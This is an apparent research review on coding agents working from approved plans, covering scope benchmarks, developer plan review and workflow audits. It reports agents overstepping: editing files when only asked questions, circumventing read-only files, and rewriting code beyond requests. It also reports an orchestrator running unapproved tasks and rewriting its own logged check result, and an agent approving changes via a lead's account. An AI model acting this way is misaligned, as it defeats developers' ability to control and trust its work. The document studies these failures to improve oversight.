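| Model | With the scope statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

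Qu and colleagues see spelling out the limits in the prompt as a problem for benchmark design, because the agent then only has to match its actions to the text, and the benchmark no longer measures whether it can work out the limits by itself. A plan, however, is meant to state the limits so that the agent doesn't have to guess them.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe their result as an upper bound. When they varied four other features at the same time, such as the style of the request and the number of distracting files, the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6, and the remaining effect could be due to chance. The pilot results also varied between runs. Without the scope statement, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of scenarios with one random seed and 6.6% with another.

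*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a similar effect on a different set of tasks. Three coding agents each attempted 128 tasks twice, once with the original request and once with a scope statement added.

| Agent | Tasks with out-of-scope changes, original request | Same, with scope statement | Correct final state, original request | Same, with scope statement |
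|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 | 0 | 25% | 94% |
| Codex | 54 | 0 | 34% | 99% |
| Qwen Code | 24 | 0 | 21% | 49% |

A checker reviewed the agents' actions during these runs, but it can't explain the zeros, because no agent proposed an out-of-scope action once it had the statement. The checker sometimes blocked legitimate actions, at rates of about 6%, 1% and 0%. Qwen Code often left tasks incomplete after it was denied permission to write to a memory file.

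The number of tasks that ended correctly rose by far more than the number with out-of-scope changes fell. For Claude Code, about 88 more tasks ended correctly, while 13 fewer had out-of-scope changes. The original requests seem to have been unclear about both what to do and what to avoid, and the statement clarified both.

These experiments are good evidence that agents usually respect a clear and correct limit on a short task. They are weaker evidence for approved plans, because the stated limits matched the scope the researchers used for scoring, while a planner can get the scope wrong.

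### How often agents overstep without a plan

The benefit of a written limit also depends on how often agents would overstep without one. That rate varies greatly with the agent and with how researchers measure it.

Qu and colleagues recorded an average rate of 10.8% across 15 combinations of agent and model in their main benchmark of 500 scenarios. The harness made a large difference, and OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates.

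Some of the same researchers then built a tougher test, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and ran four coding agents with five models each, for a total of 10,000 runs on ordinary requests. The agents showed overeager behavior in 19.51% of the runs. The rate ranged from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

The two tests disagree sharply about which agent is safest, even with the same model. The table shows the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

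| Agent | *Overeager Coding Agents* | *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.60% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.20% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.00% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.80% |

Several differences in method may explain the reversal. The earlier benchmark looked for specific forbidden actions, while SNARE also counted any run that ended with a file added or removed, even if the user would have been happy with the change. SNARE also directed more runs toward kinds of scenario that had already caused trouble, and it added small nudges to the prompt or the project files. It therefore describes its figures as elicitation rates, which measure how often the test can provoke overeager behavior and are probably higher than everyday rates.

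Many of the scenarios in both tests involve passwords, deletions or safety settings. Neither rate measures how often a coder makes an unnecessary edit like the rewritten name function, because an agent that never does anything dangerous could still tidy unrelated code.

### Behavior in realistic sessions

Artificial scenarios may also affect how agents behave. To make the setting more realistic, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from 100 real Claude Code sessions. They cut each session partway through, had one model continue it by playing the user and inventing tool outputs, and recorded how the model under test responded. They tested three models in three situations across all 100 sessions, for a total of 900 audits.

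In one situation, the user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, a user asked how feasible something was, and DeepSeek V4 Pro built it before answering.

These counts may overstate the problem. When a person checked ten of the judge's verdicts, three disagreements came from edits that affected only comments or documents. Lim and Neo's rule counts such edits, but many users would find them harmless. A planning stage can completely prevent this kind of overstepping, because a planner without editing tools can't respond to a question by making changes.

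In another situation, the task required a change to a file that turned out to be read-only. The models tried to get around the restriction in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. Some changed the file's permissions. Others copied the contents into a new file and deleted the original, or rebuilt the same function elsewhere and redirected the rest of the code to it. They mostly described the restriction as a fault to repair.

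Lim and Neo then repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer tried to do either, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions. In one of them, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and then looked for a way around it.

If software enforces a plan by refusing a write without explaining why, the coder may treat the refusal as a bug and look for another route. A written reason helps, but at least one recent model sometimes ignores it, so the coder shouldn't have permission to remove the block. Even then, the coder can rebuild the protected code in a file it is allowed to edit, and a reviewer would have to read the changes to notice.

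Serious overstepping was uncommon. On a scale from 1 to 10, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten sessions received the lowest score. The second model also simulated the projects, so some of the tool output may have been less convincing than the output in the real sessions it continued.

### Following many limits at once

Limits, like planned steps, are harder to follow all at once than one at a time. The benchmark *ANCHOR* (2026) gives agents coding tasks in existing projects with several constraints. According to Abdo and Brom, these constraints cover which code the agent may modify, the order of work, validation, tool use and reporting.

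The researchers tested 19 configurations with ten models and two harnesses, and found that compliance depended heavily on the combination of model and harness. The best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints, but met every scored requirement on only 19.0% of tasks.

These results are much worse than the near-perfect compliance in the experiments with scope statements. The most likely reason is that the scope statements addressed one issue in a fairly short task, while ANCHOR combines many kinds of constraint. ANCHOR's overall figures also include failures unrelated to scope, such as an incomplete report, so they don't show how often the agents edited the wrong code.

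For a developer who cares mainly about scope, a short list of firm limits may therefore work better than a long list of preferences.

### Unrequested changes inside permitted code

A list of permitted files can't prevent unrequested changes inside those files, and an experiment by Patel and colleagues shows how such changes can cause trouble later. The researchers removed the contents of working functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them from a description, and kept the versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then had to resolve a further issue, once with the agent-written functions and once with the original human-written ones.

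The experiment tested four models on four sets of tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent resolved fewer of the later issues when it started from agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

Standard measures of complexity didn't explain the difference. A better predictor was whether the agent-written function checked its input or handled errors differently from the original. In one case, the human-written function stopped and returned a failure code when an operation failed, while the agent's version printed certain errors and carried on. The existing tests didn't detect the change, but it later caused a test for the further issue to fail.

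Patel and colleagues examined 262 cases in which the agent's version differed from the human code in more than style and only the attempt that started from the human code succeeded. A judging model traced 54 of the failures (20.6%) directly to the earlier difference. The researchers didn't identify the causes of most of the other failures.

The comparison somewhat favors the human code, because the tests for the later issue were written with the original functions in mind. The agents didn't necessarily break an instruction either, since the descriptions couldn't cover every detail. Plans have the same limitation, and can prevent such changes only if they describe the behavior, such as what the function should do when an operation fails.

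The study also found that the agent was more likely to fail when its later patch added more lines on agent-written code than on human-written code. The extra lines may have caused some failures, or they may just be a sign that the agent was struggling.

### Edits that planning introduces

Planning can also enlarge the scope before the coder starts. In the astropy case from *Adversarial Review*, a reviewer's hypothetical question led to unneeded changes. The failed patch was only eight lines longer than the one that worked. Small out-of-scope edits can therefore do as much damage as large ones, and a limit on patch size would be unlikely to catch them.

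The same kind of discussion also helped fix a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, where clearing a chart made hidden labels reappear. An agent working directly added 45 lines that tried to restore the labels' settings after the program had erased them. With a reviewer and a critic, the agent found the code that erased the settings and corrected it in about 20 lines. Only this version passed the hidden tests. The reviewer at first made the same mistake as the agent working directly, but the critic corrected it.

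The right fix was in a different file from the wrong one, so if someone had approved a plan based on the first diagnosis, a strict file limit would have kept the coder from making the right fix. This is why questioning a plan before approval is useful, but the questions need a limit too. The reviewer's question in the astropy case was reasonable, but it was a mistake to turn it into extra work without checking whether the request called for it.

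Across all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 75.2% with the reviewer and critic and 71.6% without them, so the discussion helped slightly more often than it hurt. These figures count only whether the tests passed, and the paper doesn't report how often the discussions added out-of-scope edits. It suggests having the critic also check scope. A person approving a plan can check scope too, by asking which part of the request each planned change serves.

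### Outdated conventions

A plan can also mislead an agent through the conventions it specifies. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested what happens when written conventions no longer match the code. They built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file such as AGENTS.md that specified one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require messages to go through Python's print function, while the code used a logging system. Claude Code and Codex CLI then added a feature to each project.

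The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. It tended to describe the code as wrong.

In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI went further and rewrote working code to match the file, although the request only asked for a new feature. These runs removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, 17 of the 20 runs failed them. In one project, the agent replaced a set of named values with plain text, so the tests referred to names that no longer existed.

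Xu and Wu attribute this to how a model receives information. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction and the existing code as tool output. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool output, partly so that hidden text in a web page can't take control of an agent. The same training leads models to prioritize an outdated convention in the instruction file over the code it used to describe.

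To test this explanation, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file. If the documentation and the code disagreed, the agents were to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report each inconsistency.

| Measure | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
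| Runs that passed all tests | 89.4% | 100% |

Claude Code didn't rewrite existing code in either condition. A run counted as a rewrite only if it removed at least 20 lines from existing Python files, so smaller unneeded edits may still have occurred.

The experiment didn't involve approved plans, but the coder receives a plan as an instruction too. In the to-do example, the plan specifies year-month-day dates, like the rest of the app. If the planner had copied an outdated format from an instruction file, the developer might have approved it without checking, and the coder would probably have followed it. At worst, the coder might also have converted the app's existing dates. Outdated instruction files seem to be common. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed after they were added.

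A planner can reduce this risk by naming existing code that uses each convention, so that the reviewer can check it. But the code should not always take priority over the instruction file. A team that has just adopted a new convention may update the file first and convert the code gradually, in which case Xu and Wu's sentence would make agents keep writing code in the old style. Their experiment covered only projects with outdated instruction files, so a plan for a project in transition should state which convention new code must follow and whether the coder may convert old code.

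## Studies of developers reviewing and approving plans

Approving a plan gives developers a chance to catch a missing file, an unstated requirement or an outdated convention before the coding agent acts on it. This works only if they read the plan closely, and interviews suggest that many don't.

### How developers read plans

Before building a planning tool, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with coding agents, most of them at large software companies. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little scrutiny. One spent "less than five minutes" on a plan but checked the resulting code line by line. Another read a page at most, and said that reading one section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. A third participant said that constant requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter,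 Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Half of the interviewees had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the code. Those who expected to inspect the code were relying on a careful review, which may become less likely with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 repeat reviewers. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. They may have grown careless or learned which changes needed less scrutiny.

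Other developers rely on the plan and barely look at the code. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees hardly reviewed finished code, explaining, "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found the same habit in interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. Several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," one said. Most interviewees also rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

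Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from their plans, so reviewing only the plan is risky. Felder and colleagues interviewed a developer who had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the code. A reviewer who read only the plan would have missed the omission.

Developers can miss problems in a plan even when they read it closely. The interviewees mostly checked whether the agent had understood their request, which is easier than checking whether its proposal would work. One plan relied on a component that a network restriction made unusable, but the restriction was documented only deep in another team's wiki. Another interviewee said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A planner can't find those by reading code, and a reviewer can't tell from the finished plan that anything is missing.

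*The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* (Leth, 2026) gives an example from app development with Claude Code. The agent proposed keeping a user's list of categories in the app's settings. Leth asked what would happen to someone with two devices. The settings didn't sync between them, so the list had to move into the app's main data. Leth complains that a considered choice and an arbitrary default read exactly alike in a plan.

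### Approval rates and misplaced trust

A poor plan can do more harm than no plan, so it matters whether developers reject the poor ones when reviewing them. Engineers at the software company Atlassian approved most of the plans an agent wrote for them but used little of the resulting code.

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a coding agent that ran on GPT-4 inside Atlassian's task tracker. Its planner picks the files relevant to a task and describes how to change each one. The engineer can edit the file list and the descriptions. Once the engineer approves the plan, HULA's coding component writes the changes. Atlassian made HULA available to 260 staff in July 2024 and to 2,600 by mid-September. The table shows what happened to the tasks staff tried it on. A pull request is a proposal to add finished code to the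 shared project, and merging it means accepting the proposal.

| Stage | Tasks | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged the code | 56 | 59% |

Only 13% of the approved plans led to merged code. Approving a plan committed the engineers to little, because they could still throw the code away, so the 82% approval rate may reflect only their curiosity about what the coder would produce.

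In a survey of 109 users, 71% agreed that HULA had picked relevant files, but only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the task. The survey asked about HULA in general, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the approval rate, but they make it likely that engineers approved some plans they had doubts about.

The file lists would also have been a poor basis for strict enforcement. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ran HULA without human help on 369 tasks that Atlassian's engineers had already completed, it found an average of 30% of the files that needed changing, compared with 86% on SWE-bench Verified. The Atlassian tasks had much shorter descriptions and came from a wider range of projects. Blocking writes to unlisted files would have made most of the Atlassian tasks impossible to finish unless an engineer had corrected the list first.

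Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports about 900 merged pull requests. This shows that engineers kept using the tool, but neither source compares HULA with an agent that skips the approval step.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested more directly whether people can tell a good plan from a flawed one. They had 248 crowd workers complete six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as setting alarms and exchanging currency, with an assistant based on GPT-3.5. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans. The researchers asked everyone whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

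Participants who couldn't edit trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones. Between 79% and 97% of them trusted each flawed plan, compared with 81% to 97% for each correct plan.

Some flaws mattered more than others. In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both in one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it missed a transaction every time. At least 80% of these participants still trusted the plan. Another flawed plan led to the correct result in more than 70% of runs, so trusting it was less of a mistake than the scoring implies.

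Editing didn't help people judge the plans, and it often made good plans worse. On a five-point scale, it raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.3 but lowered the scores of the three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. For the alarm task, 89% to 95% of participants who left the plan alone got the right result, compared with 75% to 82% of those who could edit it.

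He and colleagues suspect that the flawed plans misled people by being clearly organized and covering most of what the task required, but the experiment didn't test this. Every participant saw a plan, so the experiment also can't show that plans make people more trusting than having no plan, although Felder and colleagues cite it as evidence that they can. Developers should be better at judging plans for their own code than crowd workers are at judging plans for an unfamiliar assistant, but that advantage shrinks when developers work on code they don't know.

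Liking a plan isn't good evidence that it will work. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people answered multi-step questions with the help of plans written by language models. They succeeded about as often with plans they disliked as with plans they preferred. They tended to prefer plans that were short or closely resembled the question, but neither feature predicted whether a plan would help.

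### A plan designed for review

Felder and colleagues built WAYPOINT to make the hidden parts of a plan visible. It is an extension for the code editor VS Code that works with existing agents, including Claude Code and Codex. WAYPOINT gives the planner instructions for writing a plan with these parts:

- **Scope:** what the plan excludes, which code and documents the agent inspected, and which sources it couldn't reach.
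- **Assumptions:** what the plan takes for granted, with the evidence for each assumption.
- **Decisions:** the chosen approach, the reason for it and the alternatives the planner rejected, with a flag if the choice departs from the request or the existing code.
- **Checks:** yes-or-no criteria at the end of each phase. Each gives a command to run and the expected result, or says that a person has to judge the outcome.

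In the to-do example, the planner may have assumed that the helper in utils.py could convert any date to text. WAYPOINT's rules would have required it to point to code that supports this, name an outside source, link the assumption to a later check, or mark it as unsupported and state what would go wrong if it were false. Any of these would have drawn the developer's attention to the helper before the app crashed. But the rules only help with assumptions the planner identifies, and it can miss some even though WAYPOINT instructs it to reread the finished plan for unstated ones.

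Recording the rejected alternatives also preserves reasoning that the handoff to the coder would otherwise lose.

The developer can comment on any passage, edit the text, add or remove checks, and reject an assumption or decision. Anything they don't reject counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this rule so that people wouldn't have to click through another series of confirmations. But the record looks the same whether the developer agreed with an assumption or never read it.

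After the plan is approved, the coder receives separate instructions to run each check and attach the evidence. The plan is still advisory, because the coder can override a failed check by giving a reason.

### Sixteen developers compare two ways of planning

To compare WAYPOINT with ordinary plan mode, Felder and colleagues had 16 developers plan two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One feature was a trash folder for restoring deleted bookmarks, and the other let users arrange and pin bookmarks within a list. Each developer planned one feature with WAYPOINT and the other with their agent's ordinary plan mode, and the researchers varied the order and which feature was paired with which planning method. Half the developers used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers stopped once they had accepted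 a plan and never saw the resulting code.

The agents took about as long to write the first plan with WAYPOINT as with ordinary plan mode. Reviewing and revising the plan then took an average of 18.0 minutes with WAYPOINT and 8.2 minutes with ordinary plan mode, including the agent's revision time. The developers sent plans back for revision 21 times in each condition but asked for different changes.

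| What the developers' requests concerned | Ordinary plan mode | WAYPOINT |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, checks or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Required behavior | 7 | 15 |
| How to implement something | 7 | 6 |
| Clarification | 11 | 17 |
| More detail | 3 | 8 |
| Layout and wording of the plan | 12 | 7 |
| The agent's way of working | 8 | 2 |
| Approval of a specific part | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 54 | 83 |

With WAYPOINT, the developers made 35 requests about tests or behavior, up from 13. They also spent less effort making the plan readable.

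Much of the increase may come from the longer review. If we include requests about implementation, the developers made one of these three kinds of request about every seven minutes in both conditions. The format may have encouraged them to keep reading, which would be useful in itself. But they had also just watched a tutorial on WAYPOINT's features and knew they were in a study, so they may have used it more thoroughly than they would at work. Even then, 7 of the 32 sessions contained no requests.

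The developers rated several aspects of WAYPOINT higher than ordinary plan mode on a five-point scale. Their average rating for control was 4.13 against 3.25, and they felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions (3.81 against 3.13). They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes (3.88 against 3.38, p = 0.035). The researchers tested many questionnaire items separately, so a result as weak as the last one could be due to chance.

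The evidence that the developers understood more was weaker. Fifteen of the 16 said that WAYPOINT gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a comprehension quiz didn't differ significantly. They answered the quiz from memory, and it had only three questions, two about the structure of the project and one about how the plan met a particular requirement. With 16 people, such a short quiz could easily miss a modest improvement.

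It is still worrying that the developers became more willing to hand over the work without a measurable gain in understanding, as we would expect if a well-presented plan mainly increased their trust. They also didn't rate the WAYPOINT plans as significantly more likely to be correct. Felder and colleagues argue that a developer doesn't need to understand the whole project to approve a plan, as long as they can judge its scope, assumptions and evidence. That seems right, but the quiz mostly tested knowledge of the project, so it can't show whether WAYPOINT helped developers make those judgments. A better test would be to plant plausible errors in plans, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) did for writing tasks, and count how many of them the reviewers catch.

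The agents accepted nearly everything the developers asked for. Of the 127 requests about a plan's content, 111 appeared in the accepted plan, 14 needed only an explanation, and 2 had no effect. Agents this compliant will also accept bad suggestions. Leth found that Claude Code usually gave in to objections even when its original answer had been right, and then argued that the objection was correct. Felder and colleagues didn't assess whether the requests improved the plans, so some may have made them worse, as many of the edits in He and colleagues' experiment did.

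### From the accepted plan to the code

Felder and colleagues then had agents implement all 32 accepted plans without human help. For comparison, agents also built the features 16 times without a plan. All 48 implementations passed every test the researchers had written for the two features, with 15 tests for the trash folder and 13 for list ordering.

Because every version passed all the tests, the results can't show whether planning made any of them better. The tests also covered only the database and the server, although the developers' tickets called for changes to the visible interface and the background programs that handle search. One run with an ordinary plan passed every feature test even though it stopped after the server work, omitted the planned web and mobile changes, and failed type checking, an automatic check that the code uses each kind of data consistently.

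Felder and colleagues report only the feature tests for the unplanned runs. They give no figures for time, cost, type checking or damage to existing tests, so a fairer comparison with the planned runs isn't possible. The study therefore offers no evidence that planning improved the code and very little evidence that it didn't.

The study has more evidence on whether the coder did what the developers had asked for. The researchers took all 51 requests about behavior, implementation or tests that were included in an accepted plan and that they could trace in the code or the agent's recorded actions. They call these requests commitments.

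| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | WAYPOINT |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments kept | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Runs that added tests | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Average number of tests added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Runs that caused an existing test to fail | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Runs that passed type checking | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Average time to implement | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost to implement | $3.29 | $4.15 |

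One broken commitment shows how much the feature tests could miss. A developer planning the trash folder in ordinary plan mode noticed that the feature would affect 83 places in the code. To avoid changing each one, they asked for a shared data layer, a single module that would handle access to bookmarks, so that the rule for hiding deleted bookmarks could be written once. The accepted plan made building this module its first phase.

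The coder created the module but connected only one of the 83 places to it. It gave the others their own filters, spread across 34 files. The feature worked and passed every test, but anyone who later changes the rule will have to update every copy, and deleted bookmarks could reappear wherever they miss one. A reviewer who knew the plan could have found the problem by checking how many places used the new module. Comparing the changed files with the planned ones might not have exposed it, because following the plan would have changed many of the same files.

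In another case, a developer asked the agent to finish by checking its work against each requirement in the original ticket. The accepted plan included this step, but the coder never carried it out.

### Why more commitments survived with WAYPOINT

WAYPOINT's higher adherence, 94% against 61% for ordinary plan mode, seems to have an explanation other than better plan review. Six of the seven commitments that agents broke under ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. Only the seventh, the shared data layer, concerned code design. Both of WAYPOINT's failures were in the code itself. One agent built the server side of a restore feature but not its interface, and another used a sorting method that the plan had explicitly ruled out.

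The two conditions were about equal on changes to what the software should do. The counts imply that agents kept all seven of these commitments from the ordinary plans and 14 of the 15 from the WAYPOINT plans. Nearly all of the difference between the conditions therefore comes from tests and working procedure. WAYPOINT's instructions tell the coder to run every check and record the result, so an ordinary plan might have done just as well if its coder had received the same instructions.

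The two sets of commitments also differed in size and content from the start. WAYPOINT's included more requests about tests, and its format turns such requests into separate criteria with a command and an expected result, which are easier to carry out than a sentence in the middle of an ordinary plan. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the sets differed and present the counts only as a description.

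The sample was also small, with 51 commitments from 13 developers, so a few unusual sessions could have changed the result. Two more kept commitments would have raised ordinary plan mode's rate from 61% to 72%. Both features belonged to the same app, and the researchers who judged the outcomes had also built WAYPOINT. To isolate the plan's effect, a study would need to give both kinds of plan to coders with identical instructions and use judges who don't know which kind produced each result.

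WAYPOINT's implementations took 45% longer and cost 26% more than ordinary runs, but they also included more than twice as many new tests. Some of those tests may have prevented the failures that two ordinary runs caused, although a difference of two runs in 16 could easily be chance.

WAYPOINT also left a record for a reviewer to inspect. Its 16 plans contained 210 checks. The agents marked all 161 checks they could run as complete, with evidence attached, and left the other 49 for a person. Yet one of the 16 implementations failed type checking and two commitments went unfulfilled, so marking every check complete doesn't prove that the coder followed the plan. Felder and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's account of its work separate from any independent check. Because the developers in the study never saw the code or these records, the study didn't test whether an approved plan helps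 reviewers find the deviations it failed to prevent.

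## Records from projects that work from approved plans

Developers who work from approved plans every day leave longer records than a single study session does, including specifications, logs, changed files and their own accounts of how the work went. Hardly any include a comparison with the same work done without a plan, so the records are more useful for finding where the process fails than for measuring whether it reduces errors.

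### Spec-driven development

Many of these projects use spec-driven development. Before any code exists, the developer and the agent write a specification of what the software should do, then a plan for building it, then a list of tasks. The agent writes the code from these documents instead of from a chat. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, calls code "the implementation detail of the specification". Together, the approved documents serve as the approved plan.

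The practice is new and has spread quickly. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public projects on GitHub, nearly all of them added in 2025 or later.

### An audit of nine features

Abdo and Brom audited their own use of a workflow they designed for Claude Code. It has six stages: a record of the product decision, a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. The user has to approve each document before the next stage begins. A separate agent with read-only tools reviews each document against a fixed list of defects.

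During execution, the main agent, called the orchestrator, hands each task to an executor limited to that task's files. After every block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project's main folder with a list of file sizes and modification times recorded at the start of the round. It should stop the round if it finds an undeclared change.

Claude Code enforces the reviewer's restriction to read-only tools. Nearly everything else is only an instruction, including the rule that the round should stop. The orchestrator decides whether to stop and also writes the record of each check.

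The audit covers all nine features, across seven projects, that Abdo and Brom worked on with the final version of the workflow between September 11 and the end of October 2026. Four were software: a numerical solver in Fortran, a test of a trading strategy and two parts of a video-analysis program. The other five were revisions of two technical books, two pieces of work for a research article, and the paper about the workflow.

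The agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks. Almost all of the unfinished tasks were in the two book revisions, where the agents had completed 63 of 354 when the study ended. They completed 225 of 227 in the other seven features. These counts don't measure the quality of the work.

#### What the file checks found

The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, and four of these stopped the work.

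| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| A file-sync program | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, apparently at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| A test command that rebuilt unlisted files | 1 | 0 |
| The executor | 1 | 1 |

Most of the alarms therefore had nothing to do with the agent. The sync program created temporary files and changed modification times, and a check based on file sizes and times couldn't distinguish these changes from real work. Comparing the files' contents would remove some of these false alarms.

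The true number of undeclared changes is higher than 11. When Abdo and Brom read every entry in the logs, they found more that the orchestrator had recorded as clean. On at least three occasions, the orchestrator also took a new starting list that already included changes made outside any task. Once one task has declared a file, the check also misses changes that later tasks in the same round make to it.

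The executor left only one undeclared change in the folder, a set of cache files from a syntax check that nobody had requested, and the inventory flagged them. While working on the same feature, the executor also refactored code that nobody had asked it to change. The inventory didn't flag this, presumably because the task allowed edits to the file containing that code. The same weakness would let a coder add sorting to api.py in the to-do example.

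The logs also contain 430 entries for problems that someone noticed but left alone, as the workflow requires of the executor. Recording a problem didn't guarantee that anyone would deal with it. In one book, the executor noted in four tasks that the text never mentioned two of the figures, but nobody acted until the authors found the problem while reading the chapter.

#### An ambiguous reply and a rewritten result

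The most serious failures came from the orchestrator, and two of them occurred in the same episode. During a book revision, it asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The authors told it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator took this as permission to replace the figures and added four tasks to the approved list.

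The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them to the executor without getting another review or asking the authors. The authors objected once they saw the new figures and ordered the orchestrator to restore the old ones.

Restoring the figures changed files that no task had declared, so the next check failed and the orchestrator logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change the logged result to "yes, continued". The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the orchestrator carried on and checked the next block four minutes later, with no message from the authors in between.

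The authors had ordered the change that set off the alarm, so the rewritten entry wouldn't have hidden anything harmful. But an agent that can edit the result of its own check could hide a harmful change the same way. Because the task list had changed without approval, the executor could have followed it perfectly and still made changes the authors didn't want.

Abdo and Brom suggest moving the checks, the stops and the approval of new tasks into software that the agent can't change. They also suggest a formal way for users to request changes during a round, since their own requests caused several of the undeclared changes. They tested neither idea.

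A recorded approval may not come from a person. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Adam Manji of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each code change. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under this rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

#### What the reviewer found

The reviewer's reports survive for four of the projects. They contain 508 findings on 20 documents, and 75 were "blocking", meaning the orchestrator had to fix them before giving the document to the user. Fifteen of the 20 documents had at least one blocking finding in their first review, including every specification and every task list. The most common blocking findings were technical claims without proof, acceptance criteria that depended on opinion, and tests that nobody could run as written. A reviewer can't reliably compare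 code with a plan that has these gaps, so finding them early should be useful.

Nobody verified that the findings were real defects, though. Under the reviewer's instructions, "no defect found" should be the usual answer, but it appeared in only 5 of the 111 reports. The documents may have been poor, or a model given a list of possible defects may tend to report some even when there are none.

The orchestrator also requested far more reviews than its instructions called for. In the three projects with session transcripts, it ordered 51 repeat reviews. Thirty of these followed a report with no blocking findings, and those 30 accounted for about half of the text the reviewer processed in these projects. Six of the 30 found a blocking problem. The documents had changed between reviews, so the earlier reviews may have missed these problems or the revisions may have introduced them.

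The reviewer was also less independent than intended. In 39 of 81 recorded requests, the orchestrator added remarks of its own, such as claims that it had already fixed earlier findings.

#### Why the executor's record doesn't show that the controls worked

The executor left only one undeclared change in 288 completed tasks, but Abdo and Brom had no comparison group, so it is unknown how often it would have strayed from the plans without the file lists or the checks. Nearly all the recorded work ran on Claude Opus 5, which might have kept to small, precisely worded tasks anyway.

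The authors also designed the workflow, were its only users and supplied all the cases. Claude Code analyzed logs that it had written itself, and no second person checked how it classified the events. Separate agent sessions found errors in the first version of the analysis, and the authors corrected them. The reported failures are more convincing than the reported successes, because the authors had little reason to invent them and the logs describe them in detail.

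The records also suggest that plans help agents resume work, a benefit unrelated to deviations. One book revision ran in eight rounds over fifteen days, and agents could continue it from the ticked tasks and the log.

### A large refactoring from a frozen specification

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a much larger change in a single project. The agent, AICode, reorganized part of its own code, which had 717,725 lines in 3,648 files. Until then, closing a panel ended the AI request running in it. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue, and the reopened panel to resume the live output without losing or repeating text. Much of the code depended on the panel staying open.

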